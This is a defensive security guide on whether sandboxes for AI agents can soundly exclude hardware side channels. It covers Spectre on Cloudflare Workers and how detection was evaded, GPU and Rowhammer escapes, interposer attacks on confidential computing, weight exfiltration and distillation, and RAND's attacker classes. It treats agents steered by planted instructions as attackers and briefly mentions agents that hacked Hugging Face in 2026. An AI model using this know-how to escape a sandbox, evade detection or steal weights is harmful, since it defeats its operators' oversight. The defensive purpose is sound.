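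The team didn't consider 120 bits an hour an immediate threat, but warned that slow attacks often need only more engineering to become practical. With Cloudflare, they developed Dynamic Process Isolation, which moves suspicious scripts into their own processes. A Spectre attack makes the processor guess wrongly at branches in the code, and the processor counts these wrong guesses. The system divides this count by the number of times the processor looks up the address of an instruction, and isolates scripts with abnormal results. In production it wrongly flagged 0.61% of scripts, which kept working, though less efficiently.

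### The 2026 reassessment

In August 2026, Cloudflare published the results of a new test that its researchers had carried out in 2024 and early 2025. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen describe how a script on the production service read a login token that the team had planted in another script. Getting both scripts into the same process was easy, because Cloudflare usually started the victim's script in the attacker's process when the attacker's script called it.

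Much of the increase in speed came from better amplification. The attack arranged the cache so that one leaked bit caused a long series of fast or slow reads, instead of repeating the whole leak to gain every few nanoseconds. This produced a timing difference of about 0.4 milliseconds before other activity on the machine disturbed the cache. Schwarzl and colleagues then repeated the process to increase the difference. In 253 sessions over 28 hours, they measured a median difference of 1.17 milliseconds, and the slow case took longer than the fast case in every session.

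The researchers also tried several clocks. One in Stockholm, about 1,200 km from the data centre, could still measure fractions of a millisecond. The best clock was on the same machine as the attacking script, in a separate Cloudflare container service. That service allows native code, which can read the precise processor timer that the script's own service withholds. The researchers see no way to prevent remote timing if an attacker can connect to outside computers, and most coding agents have some network access.

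Dynamic Process Isolation missed the attack for two reasons. It isolated a script only after the script had finished, and the attacker could keep one running for hours. The constant messages to the clock also made the script run a lot of ordinary code, which lowered the ratio of wrong guesses to address look-ups, the warning sign of an attack. For example, an attack that causes 900 wrong guesses for every 1,000 look-ups has a ratio of 0.9. If the messages add 9,000 look-ups, the ratio falls to 0.09, and the script looks like one that just uses the network heavily.

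The researchers had some advantages over a real attacker. They kept both scripts on one machine so that the results would be comparable, and an internal Cloudflare tool gave them a memory address for one of the preliminary experiments. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years, but this is only moderately reassuring because its detection system had not detected its own researchers' test.

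### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare improved its detection of scripts that run for a long time or use the network heavily. It also made two changes to memory, including adopting a V8 feature that replaces full memory addresses with offsets that can reach only a limited range. The attack had relied on one of the few kinds of object that still contained a full address. The researchers confirmed in a local test that the feature stopped their method. But some objects don't use it yet, and other forms of Spectre may still work.

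In September 2025, Cloudflare also began using memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and blocks access by code without the matching key. Only about 12 keys are available for thousands of scripts. If Cloudflare assigned them at random, an attacker's script would have a different key from the victim's 11 times out of 12, so the keys would block about 92% of attempts. But an attacker could start more scripts, and with 12 independent tries, the chance of at least one match would be about 65%.

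Cloudflare closes this gap by combining the two measures. It never uses the same key twice within any 32 gigabytes of memory, and offsets reach at most 8 gigabytes, so a read outside its own area should land in memory protected by a different key. Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that frozen clocks and detection were not enough, and that hardware-enforced protection is the most effective defence when customers share a process.

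Cloudflare could make these changes because it controls the languages its customers use, the software that runs their scripts and the machines that software runs on. It can also deploy a V8 security fix within a day. A developer whose sandbox is installed on other people's computers can't do any of this for them.

On 12 August 2026, Cloudflare's public *Security model* documentation still stated that the company had not managed to develop a remote timing attack that worked in production, although its researchers had developed one more than a year earlier. A threat model that includes side channels can therefore also be out of date, and an operator who relies on one should check when the developer last tested it.

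## Controls that cover what the sandbox does not

Four parties can add controls against attacks that a sandbox does not stop: the operator of the host machine, the maker of its hardware, the provider of the model and the owner of the site where the machine is kept. One person may fill several of these roles. A developer who runs a model on a workstation is the operator, the provider and the site owner. A company that rents a cloud GPU can choose the machine and some of its settings, but it cannot control who enters the building.

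### Separate machines and separate GPUs

The host operator's most effective control is to keep the weights and the agent's tools on different machines. They then share no cache, memory chip or GPU, so attacks that rely on running on the same machine as the weights stop working, including undiscovered ones. The agent can still query the model and time its answers. Some capacity sits idle, because servers reserved for sandboxes can't take on inference work when sandbox demand is low. The placement rule also has to be strict, because the software that places workloads may not follow a mere preference when machines run short.

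If a sandbox must run on a server that also holds weights, the operator should give it a whole GPU, so that no other program competes for that GPU's caches or processing time. This leaves some hardware unused. Four jobs that each keep a GPU busy a fifth of the time could take turns on one card, but they need four cards if each gets its own. The jobs also share the rest of the server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between separate GPUs through the main memory that both use, and the links between GPUs leak too. A whole GPU also does not prevent an escape by Rowhammer, because the attacker flips bits in the memory of its own card.

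Hardware partitions such as NVIDIA's MIG are the next choice. They waste less capacity than whole GPUs and should block attacks that measure time slices. However, *PAGE404* (2026), which presents another attack on GPU isolation, cites *Migraine*, a side-channel attack between MIG partitions. *Migraine* exploits delays when programs in different partitions cause page faults at the same time. A partition is therefore a reasonable boundary between teams in one company, but a weak one between an unknown customer's agent and valuable weights.

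Time-slicing is the least preferred option, and Google Cloud advises against it for sandboxed workloads. An operator with no alternative can at least restrict each GPU to one customer's programs.

### Clearing and correcting GPU memory

Clearing a GPU's memory between jobs prevents the next program from reading what the last one left there. A GPU with 80 GB of memory that writes 2 TB a second can do this in about 40 milliseconds, which hardly matters between jobs that last minutes. The small memories on the chip need clearing too, because the LeftoverLocals attack reads those. Clearing doesn't protect against a program that runs at the same time as its target.

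Error correction stops the simpler Rowhammer attacks. According to the GPUHammer team, it slows inference on an RTX A6000 by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. GPUThor got past error correction on that card but caused repeated crashes over several days, so an operator who watches for uncorrectable memory errors would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

The operator should also enable the IOMMU, although *GPUBreach* (2026) got past it.

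### Settings on the host's processor

With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), two programs can run on one processor core at the same time and share its small buffers. The kernel can clear those buffers when it switches from one program to another, but it doesn't switch between programs that are running side by side. According to the documentation of Flatcar, a version of Linux for running containers, software can't fully fix two families of Intel flaws while SMT is on. Flatcar still leaves SMT on by default for compatibility.

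Disabling SMT reduces computing power and doesn't prevent every leak by itself. Weissman and colleagues found five combinations of a Medusa attack and a victim program that leaked data between Firecracker microVMs. Disabling SMT stopped one of them, having the host's kernel clear its buffers stopped four, and only both together stopped all five.

A less restrictive option is core scheduling, a Linux feature that lets programs share a core only if they belong to the same trusted group. Google Cloud uses it for gVisor sandboxes. Google also disables SMT by default for sandboxes on Intel machines but leaves it on for AMD machines, because the Intel machines are more exposed to this kind of flaw. Customers pay for the same number of virtual processors either way.

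Memory deduplication is another setting to turn off. To save space, the kernel looks for memory pages with identical contents and keeps a single shared copy. Two virtual machines that the operator meant to separate can then share a page, and a program in one can use the cache to detect when the other reads it. Writing to a shared page also takes longer because the kernel must first copy it, so an attacker who creates a page and later finds it slow to write learns that another program has a page with the same contents.

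Turning deduplication off uses more memory. A hundred microVMs that each hold the same 50 MB of system files need 5 GB for them instead of 50 MB. Firecracker's recommended settings still disable deduplication. The recommendations also include using memory that resists Rowhammer and disabling or securing swap, which moves pages from memory to disk.

Finally, the operator should let only administrators read performance and power counters. Mohammadi and colleagues cite *DeepTheft*, in which attackers used power readings to infer the architecture of models running on CPUs. Developers will lose a useful tool for tuning their code, so it makes sense to restore access on machines that hold no secrets.

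### How memory encryption and attestation work

All the controls so far assume that the host has not been compromised. If an agent escapes its sandbox and takes over the host, it can change every setting. Confidential computing is meant to protect a workload even then.

In confidential computing, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. On a server, the protected unit is usually a confidential virtual machine. The processor holds the virtual machine's encryption key and never gives it to the host's kernel or hypervisor. When the virtual machine reads its memory, the processor decrypts the data, but if the host reads the same memory, it gets an error or encrypted data.

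Encryption doesn't tell the owner of the weights whether a distant machine is using it, or what software is running there. Attestation addresses this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint, using an attestation key that stems from a secret in the chip.
3. The owner checks the signature against certificates from the chip's maker, then compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
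4. If both checks succeed, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.

A GPU needs its own version of this. In NVIDIA's system, the GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces a separate attestation report, and the hardware encrypts the connection between CPU and GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the links between GPUs, while the newer B100 generation encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) likewise describes the weights on a B200, which belongs to the newer generation, as encrypted both in the GPU's memory and on the links between GPUs.

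Confidential computing helps protect model weights from a sandboxed agent only if the agent's tools run outside the confidential virtual machine that holds the weights. The encryption does not protect the weights from tools running inside that machine.

### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with and without protection. Protection slowed inference by about 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings, and by 30% to 40% with the standard settings of common inference software. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%.

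The arithmetic on the GPU was as fast as before, but communication slowed down. Encryption added about 12 microseconds to each instruction that the CPU sent to the GPU, and a model may need many instructions for each token. In a test program with about 181 instructions per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them together, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

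A company that sells confidential computing has an interest in reporting low figures, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar ones, under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the security works.

Two researchers found one defence against side channels in NVIDIA's confidential mode, which restricts the GPU's precise timers and turns off its profiling tools so that neither can reveal protected data. However, they also found a working clock in another GPU register, which suggests that an attacker could find one too.

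### Attacks on the memory modules

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that defeat this kind of protection on servers. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit the fact that, as long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can't read the data but can tell when a value reappears at an address, which is sometimes enough to work out a secret that a program is using.

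Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. From an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date, they extracted a key that let them sign any attestation report. They could then pass off unprotected software as a confidential virtual machine.

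This also undermined the attestation of GPUs. The team took a valid report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, and two applications that depend on NVIDIA's confidential computing accepted it. A GPU's report therefore proves that a genuine, protected GPU exists somewhere, but not that this GPU will run the model. A model owner who releases a decryption key based on such a report could be sending the key to an attacker's machine, which would give the attacker the whole model.

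*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that discards writes to memory. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. On Intel's TDX, the team also used this to forge attestation reports. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the interposer costs under $200 and the effect on AMD's system is more limited.

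Owners can't expect an update to fix this. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. An older form of Intel's technology varied the encryption with every write, but it protected only 512 MB, and cloud servers need up to a terabyte. Intel and AMD exclude attacks that require physical access from their threat models, so a confidential virtual machine has an exclusion much like the sandbox's.

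A partial remedy is to check where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign the unique identity number of every processor in its guarded buildings. The owner of the weights then accepts an attestation report only if the processor is on the organisation's list. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and would reject a report from a machine in an attacker's workshop, even if the report were signed with a key stolen there. It can't help if somebody tampers with a listed machine. The prototype covers only CPUs, so the owner would need some other way to tie a GPU to the right server.

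### Attacks that need no physical access

Two attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines require only control of the host's software. AMD's processors keep a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. In the Fabricked attack, the host's firmware changes how the chip routes memory traffic, so the table never gets its initial contents. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the hypervisor can then read the protected memory and forge attestation reports, and that the attack worked every time. AMD has issued firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack that also corrupts the routing, by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

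These attacks matter most to a company that distrusts its cloud provider, since the provider controls the firmware. An agent that escaped its sandbox would probably still have to replace the firmware and restart the server before it could use Fabricked. An owner can reduce the risk by rejecting attestation reports from machines without the latest updates.

A client may also verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a different, compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and found that none prevented this.

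Despite these breaks, confidential computing makes theft much harder for an ordinary administrator or a remote intruder, with modest overhead, but it is a poor reason to trust a machine in an unknown location.

### The risks that remain in Cohere's design

Model Vault Encrypted, a service from the language model developer Cohere, combines confidential virtual machines with attested NVIDIA GPUs. Customers encrypt their requests for the protected environment, so neither Cohere nor the cloud provider should be able to read them. Cohere's *Security Model* says the design should withstand a malicious host or hypervisor, insiders at both companies, network attackers, and attempts to replace the software.

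It then lists what the design does not fully eliminate: timing, cache and similar attacks on the protected hardware; power and radio measurements by someone with deep physical access; and leaks through the timing and size of network traffic. Even an expensive hardware boundary therefore leaves side channels as a residual risk, and Cohere states this more clearly than many sandbox developers do.

Cohere gives each customer dedicated machines, which keeps other customers' programs away from the shared parts of a chip. Encryption alone does not do this. Cohere's promise covers prompts and responses, so a company that wants to protect its own weights would need a separate commitment. It should also ask about memory interposers, because the physical attacks that Cohere gives as examples are harder to carry out than fitting an interposer, a cheap board that an intruder can install in minutes.

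### Limits on scores and queries

Nothing in the hardware stops a model from answering questions, so the model's provider has to control extraction through queries. The simplest step is to stop returning the scores of individual tokens and remove the setting that lets users adjust them. The known attack on a language model's last layer then lacks the data it needs, but customers lose a way to judge how certain a model is and a way to ban particular words.

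Adding noise to the scores is a compromise. If the server adds fresh random noise to every answer, an attacker can remove 90% of it by sending the same prompt 100 times and averaging the results. Making the noise depend only on the prompt prevents this, because every repetition then returns the same score.

Query limits slow every attack of this kind. Finding the width of OpenAI's ada model took up to 2 million queries, which would take up to 200 days at a limit of 10,000 a day. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in two days, so a limit works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. Limits are even less effective against distillation, because a limit low enough to hinder the accounts in the Alibaba campaign would also stop many ordinary coding agents.

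Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, but this can lead them to suspend honest customers, and it misses answers that a distiller buys from a reseller. A company that runs its own inference server has an easier task because it knows its users. It can route the sandbox's requests through a proxy that removes the scores and counts the queries, which leaves other programs unaffected.

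### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a model's weights because they are so large. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four characters each. Its answers come to 320,000 bits a second, so a cap of 1 million bits a second would leave some room for packaging and encryption. At the capped rate, a thief would need 93 days to send out a model of 8 × 10¹² bits, compared with 2.2 hours over an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection. Using the entire allowance would also block the answers and alert the operator. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need two and a half years.

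The same cap does not protect a key. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, about the size of eight output tokens, and can be sent out in a quarter of a millisecond. To stretch that to a day, the operator would have to limit the server to one bit every five or six minutes. The cap does not protect an adapter of 20 million weights either, because all of it could be sent out in just over five minutes.

Anthropic announced limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that model weights are leaving. Anthropic described these controls as preliminary and did not publish the limits. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to take a model before being detected. Anthropic also said the work had required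 it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which is probably most of the effort for any company that tries this.

A thief can shorten the 93 days by converting the weights from 8 bits to 4 before sending them, which halves the time at some loss of quality. A thief can also take a hundredth of the weights from each of 100 servers that hold the same model. If each server has its own limit, this cuts the time to 22 hours, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic. It also has to cover storage and backups, because a thief with the decryption key can take the encrypted file from there.

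Keys need different controls. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends letting a sandbox connect only to approved destinations. It also recommends restricting which DNS servers the sandbox can use, since a program can hide data in the domain names it looks up. For credentials, NVIDIA suggests a separate service that issues short-lived tokens for the task at hand.

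### Distance, shielding and access to racks

The owner of the building has the best defences against measurements of power and radio emissions. Distance helps protect against radio measurements. Far from a source, the strength of a radio signal is inversely proportional to distance, and a signal ten times weaker requires 100 times as many traces. The antenna experiment on Llama would therefore take 136 days at 10 metres, compared with about 32 hours at 1 metre.

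This estimate assumes that the noise comes from the surroundings or the receiver. Much of it comes from other activity on the GPU and weakens with distance as the signal does, so extra distance may help less at first. An attacker can also use a more sensitive antenna. Distance protects the model's architecture even less, since ModelSpy recovered it from several metres away and through walls.

A metal enclosure can reduce the signal much further. If it lets through a hundredth of the signal's strength, the same calculation gives 37 years instead of 32 hours. But signals can escape through the openings it needs for air and cables, so owners usually fit filters to the power lines. Shielding makes maintenance and cooling harder, so it is easier to justify for a few racks that hold unreleased weights than for a whole data centre.

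Controlling who can reach the racks protects against probes, power meters and memory interposers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about these attacks, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. It also says the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, and a technician on a routine visit might well have that long.

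DDRop requires both control of the server's software and brief access to its memory slots, and Chuang and colleagues also modified the operating system in their attack. A site owner can therefore make such attacks harder by never giving one person both kinds of access. Technicians don't need administrator accounts to replace parts, and administrators seldom need to enter the room. Inspecting the memory slots after every repair and restart would catch a board left in place, but none of these measures help when the attacker owns the machine.

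### Which control covers which attack

| Attack | Main control | Who applies it | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing or counters on a shared GPU | Separate machines, or else a whole GPU | Host operator | Shared links and host memory, if the GPUs are in one server |
| Reading leftover GPU memory | Clearing memory between jobs | Host operator, with fixes from the GPU's maker | Programs that run at the same time |
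| Rowhammer on a GPU | Unaffected hardware, error correction, IOMMU | Host operator | GPUThor, on at least one card |
| Cache and Spectre attacks on a CPU | Separate machines, or else SMT and deduplication off and current updates | Host operator | Some Spectre variants, if programs still share a core |
| A compromised host reading memory | Confidential computing | Hardware maker and host operator | Memory interposers, Fabricked and Mior on AMD machines without fixes |
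| Forged or borrowed attestation | A list of processors in guarded buildings | Owner of the weights and site owner | Tampering with a listed machine |
| Extraction through scores | Fewer scores, query limits | Model provider | Many accounts, and slower attacks that use only labels |
| Distillation | Detection across accounts | Model provider | Resellers and records of other people's conversations |
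| Copying the weights file | Access rules and a cap on total outgoing data | Owner of the weights | Theft from backups or storage outside the cap |
| Leaking a key or token | Approved destinations, short-lived credentials | Sandbox operator | Use of the credential before it expires |
| Power and radio measurements | Distance, shielding, locked racks | Site owner | Insiders, better antennas |
| Sizes and timing of encrypted traffic | Padding, or answers sent whole | Model provider | Total size and overall timing |
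| Timing of shared prompt caches | A separate cache for each customer | Model provider or gateway | Users within the same organisation |
| Leaks between requests in a batch | Separate rounding for each token | Operator of the inference server | Backdoors planted in the model |

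## Deciding whether the exclusion is sound, and writing it down

An exclusion is sound if someone else prevents the excluded attack, or if the operator can bear the loss if it succeeds. The operator has to work this out for each deployment, because the sandbox's developer doesn't know what else runs on the machines.

### The procedure

1. Name the secrets. List the weights, adapters, keys, login tokens and private prompts whose loss would do harm, and the model's architecture if the company hasn't published it. Leave out any model that anyone can download.
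2. Find who can run code on hardware that touches those secrets. Weights pass through storage, backups and test machines as well as the inference server. The people who can run code there include anyone who can plant instructions in a page that the agent reads, and anyone who maintains a package that it installs.
3. Ask what that code shares with the secrets. Check processor cores, caches, main memory, GPUs, the links between GPUs and prompt caches. Use the scheduler's record of where jobs actually ran, since a diagram only shows where somebody meant them to run.
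4. Decide which adversary is realistic, given what the secrets are worth and to whom.
5. Find the owner of each missing control, meaning each control that would stop an attack and that the sandbox doesn't supply. The owner should be a particular team that knows it has the job and can confirm that the control is on.
6. Accept, change or refuse the deployment. Accept it if every missing control has an owner who has confirmed it, or if the company can live with the loss. Otherwise change it, usually by moving something to another machine. If no affordable change works, refuse it.
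7. Record the conclusion and what would reopen it.

This order saves work because an operator who finds no secrets can stop at once. If the agent's code shares no hardware with the secrets, the operator can rule out every attack that needs a program on the same chip and consider only those that use queries, network traffic or physical measurements. Choosing which adversary to assume is the least certain step, and a wrong guess does less harm when no hardware is shared.

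### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is a good starting point for defining the adversary. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC), was to succeed with each method. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

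| Class | People, time and budget | Side channels; model extraction (same scores) | Distillation | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | Exposed credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OC2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
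| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

RAND therefore considered side channels and model extraction unlikely to work for anyone less capable than a state intelligence agency, and at most 50% likely to work for the most capable states. For an OC5 attacker, it rated an armed break-in as more feasible than a side-channel attack. It also scored exposed credentials higher than side channels for every class of attacker, which supports fixing file access and passwords first.

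However, the scores are easy to misread because RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, even as one step among several. Many of its experts thought leaking a whole model through a side channel was infeasible because the weights are so large and the channels so slow. The score of 3 for OC5 probably reflects smaller steps, such as stealing a decryption key, more than leaking a whole model.

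The estimates also include the chance that the attacker can meet the attack's prerequisites. For an outsider, getting a program onto the right machine may be the hardest part. A sandboxed agent that the company runs on that machine doesn't have to do this, so an operator can't apply the score of 1 for a skilled individual to an agent that shares a GPU with the weights.

Each score also describes one attempt against an average technology company with basic security. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success, even though each would score only 1.

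According to RAND (2024), experts disagreed a good deal about side channels, and their assessments of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND also noted that the nature of extraction and distillation attacks could change very rapidly.

### The security levels

For each class of attacker, RAND describes a security level that should stop it, from SL1 for amateurs to SL5 for the top operations of the most capable states. RAND normally introduces a defence at the lowest level where the attacker scores above 1 for the attack in question. Defences aimed specifically at side channels therefore appear late:

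- SL4 includes confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output, and protection against the simplest attacks on a machine's emissions.
- SL5 adds random noise, deliberate delays and a constant inference time, so that the time taken to answer reveals nothing about the work. It also keeps stored weights on a completely isolated network.

An operator can deal with shared hardware without reaching SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024 with the products then available. SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, calls for dedicated devices to store weights. Extending that rule to the inference server would keep agents off it, whatever the company thinks of side channels. SL3 also limits the number of queries that one set of credentials can make.

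### What has changed since 2024

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later extended RAND's framework to training methods, architectural designs and similar know-how. It lists side-channel attacks and model extraction among 44 ways to steal them. Many of these insights are small enough to explain in a short conversation, so slow channels matter more for them than for weights. A 2,000-character training recipe is about 16,000 bits, which a channel of 12 bits a second would leak in 22 minutes.

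This makes attacks that recover only a model's architecture more serious for a company that hasn't published it. At the fourth of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that teams working on different secrets share as few resources as possible, or none. Some of their experts with a background in cybersecurity doubted that physical defences against side channels were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

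The new framework builds on the one for weights and doesn't replace it, so the 2024 scores still stand, even though they predate the recent attacks on GPUs and confidential computing. RAND described confidential computing as promising but not ready for production. Companies now sell it, but the parts for the TEE.fail attack cost less than RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur attacker. An amateur would still need physical access to the server.

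The agent should probably count as a capable attacker too. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 went well beyond what RAND expected of an amateur. A sandboxed agent also has permission to run code inside the company, which attackers in OC1 and OC2 lack at the start. OC3 includes insiders with few resources but a lot of access, so it is a sensible default for an agent. The 2026 breakouts didn't depend on side channels, so they are weaker evidence that an agent could carry out a cache attack.

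### A research agent on a shared GPU

Suppose a company has a server with one NVIDIA RTX A6000. A support team uses it to serve a public language model with a 20-million-weight adapter trained on clients' records. A research team wants an agent to read papers on the web and run small experiments, so the platform team gives the agent a gVisor sandbox on the same server, where it takes turns with the support team's model on the GPU. gVisor's documentation excludes side channels, and the platform team copies the exclusion into its own threat model.

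The base model is public, so the secrets are the adapter, the key that decrypts it on disk, and the support team's prompts and answers. The agent runs code on the server that holds them all. A realistic adversary is a competitor or criminal who publishes a web page or software package with planted instructions. Such an attacker may have only the budget of OC2, but can run code on that server through the agent if it follows the instructions.

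| What the agent shares with the model | What could follow | What the platform team relied on | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on the GPU | Learning which model is running, or when it is busy | The sandbox | Separate GPUs |
| Small memories on the GPU | Reading leftover parts of prompts or answers | The sandbox | Clearing memory between programs |
| The GPU's memory chips | Flipping bits, taking control of the server and copying the adapter | Error correction | A different card, or a separate server |
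| The processor and main memory | Leaking the decryption key | The sandbox | A separate server, or else host settings and updates |

The blanket exclusion is unsound because the platform team assumed that the sandbox had dealt with hardware attacks. gVisor's developers leave those attacks to the host, which the platform team runs, so no one has taken responsibility for the missing controls.

The leak-time formula, turned around, shows which secret a slow channel threatens most. If each agent job lasts T seconds, an attacker who wants a secret of S bits within one job needs a channel of

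r = S / T

To leak the adapter during an eight-hour job, the agent would need a rate of about 11,000 bits a second, more than 40 times that of the VMScape attack. To leak a 256-bit key in the same time, it would need only 32 bits an hour, and the 2021 attack on Cloudflare ran at almost four times that rate. Those attacks worked in other settings, so they don't prove that this agent could read the key.

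Control of the server would be worse because it would expose both the adapter and the key. GPUThor gained such control on the same type of card, and the platform team hasn't tested whether gVisor would stop the attack.

The team could make several changes:

- A microVM would give the agent a separate kernel. If it could use the GPU at all, it would be using the same card, so the shared hardware would remain.
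- A second GPU in the same server would end the turn-taking, but the shared main memory and the risk from Rowhammer would remain.
- A separate server for the agent would remove all the shared hardware in the table.

The exclusion is sound only if the agent runs on a separate server. The platform team has to enforce the separation with a strict placement rule and remove from the agent's server any credentials that give access to the adapter. If the agent needs a GPU for two hours a day, renting one by the hour may cost less than buying a server that stands idle for the other 22.

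If the company can't afford either, it could run the agent at night, after stopping the model and removing the adapter and the key from the server. It would have to reinstall the server from a clean copy each morning, because an agent that had taken control could leave a program behind. That is a lot of work to do reliably every day, so refusing the agent a GPU might be better.

Some risk remains after the move. The agent may take control of its new server and read whatever other agent jobs have left there. It may also be able to query the support team's model over the company network and train a copy on the answers, so the network rules should block that route unless the research needs it. The move also doesn't protect a forgotten backup of the adapter. RAND gives a criminal group or an insider a score of 3 for finding a less secure copy and a score of 1 for a side-channel attack.

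### Two simpler deployments

If a hosted model's sandbox has no GPU and runs on a separate machine from the inference server, the exclusion is sound for the model's weights.

If the model runs on the same machine as the agent's tools, the exclusion is unsound when the weights, an adapter or a key on that machine must stay secret. It is acceptable when the model is public and the machine holds nothing else worth stealing.

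### A weak exclusion and a useful one

"Side channels are out of scope" is accurate, but it doesn't tell an operator who is supposed to prevent the attacks or which changes to the deployment would make the exclusion unsafe. For the research agent on its new server, the company could write this instead:

> This sandbox does not stop a program from learning secrets through timing, caches, memory contention, power draw or radio emissions, reading data that a GPU has failed to clear, or corrupting memory by methods such as Rowhammer. It also does not stop anyone from copying a model by querying it. The company excludes these attacks because they involve no request that the sandbox could refuse, or only requests that the agent needs for its work. The platform team keeps agent jobs and the support model on separate servers, and installs updates to firmware, kernels and GPU drivers. The support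 team decides who may query its model and which scores the model returns, and the facilities team controls access to the racks. The exclusion applies only while agent jobs use only public data, the network blocks them from querying the support model, and no server that runs them holds the adapter, a copy of it, its decryption key, or a credential that gives access to any of these. An agent could still take control of its own server. The company accepts this because the server holds nothing secret, and the platform team reinstalls it every week. The exclusion lapses on 31 March 2027, or earlier if any condition fails, the platform team changes the scheduler or the type of GPU, or researchers publish an attack that recovers a whole adapter from a separate server. Agent jobs then stop until the platform team has repeated the assessment.

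An auditor can check this text against the scheduler's records, the network rules and the list of credentials on the server. The end date matters because a condition can fail unnoticed, for example when an engineer copies the adapter to an agent server for a quick test.

A developer who publishes a sandbox for others can't promise that users' machines will meet these conditions. The developer can still name the excluded attacks, give the reason for excluding them, and turn the conditions into instructions, such as "do not run this sandbox on a machine that holds secret weights". The person who installs the sandbox then adds the responsible teams and the events that void the exclusion.

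### Common mistakes

- Treating "excluded" as "impossible". An exclusion only means that the sandbox's developer promises no protection.
- Buying a stronger sandbox to fix shared hardware. The new sandbox may be harder to escape from, but its programs still use the same caches and memory chips.
- Judging the risk by the size of the weights and forgetting how small their key is.
- Assuming that "side channels" covers every attack on hardware. RAND lists the LeftoverLocals flaw, which exposed data left in GPU memory, under flaws in machine-learning software and hardware. OC3 attackers score 4 for those and only 1 for side channels.
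- Giving a control to "the cloud" or "the platform" without asking anyone there. The provider may offer a setting that the customer has to switch on.
- Studying cache attacks while the agent can read the weights file. The operator should try to open the file from inside the sandbox before doing anything else.
- Refusing every deployment that has a possible side channel. Nearly all computers have some, and a machine with a public model and no other secrets has little to lose through them.
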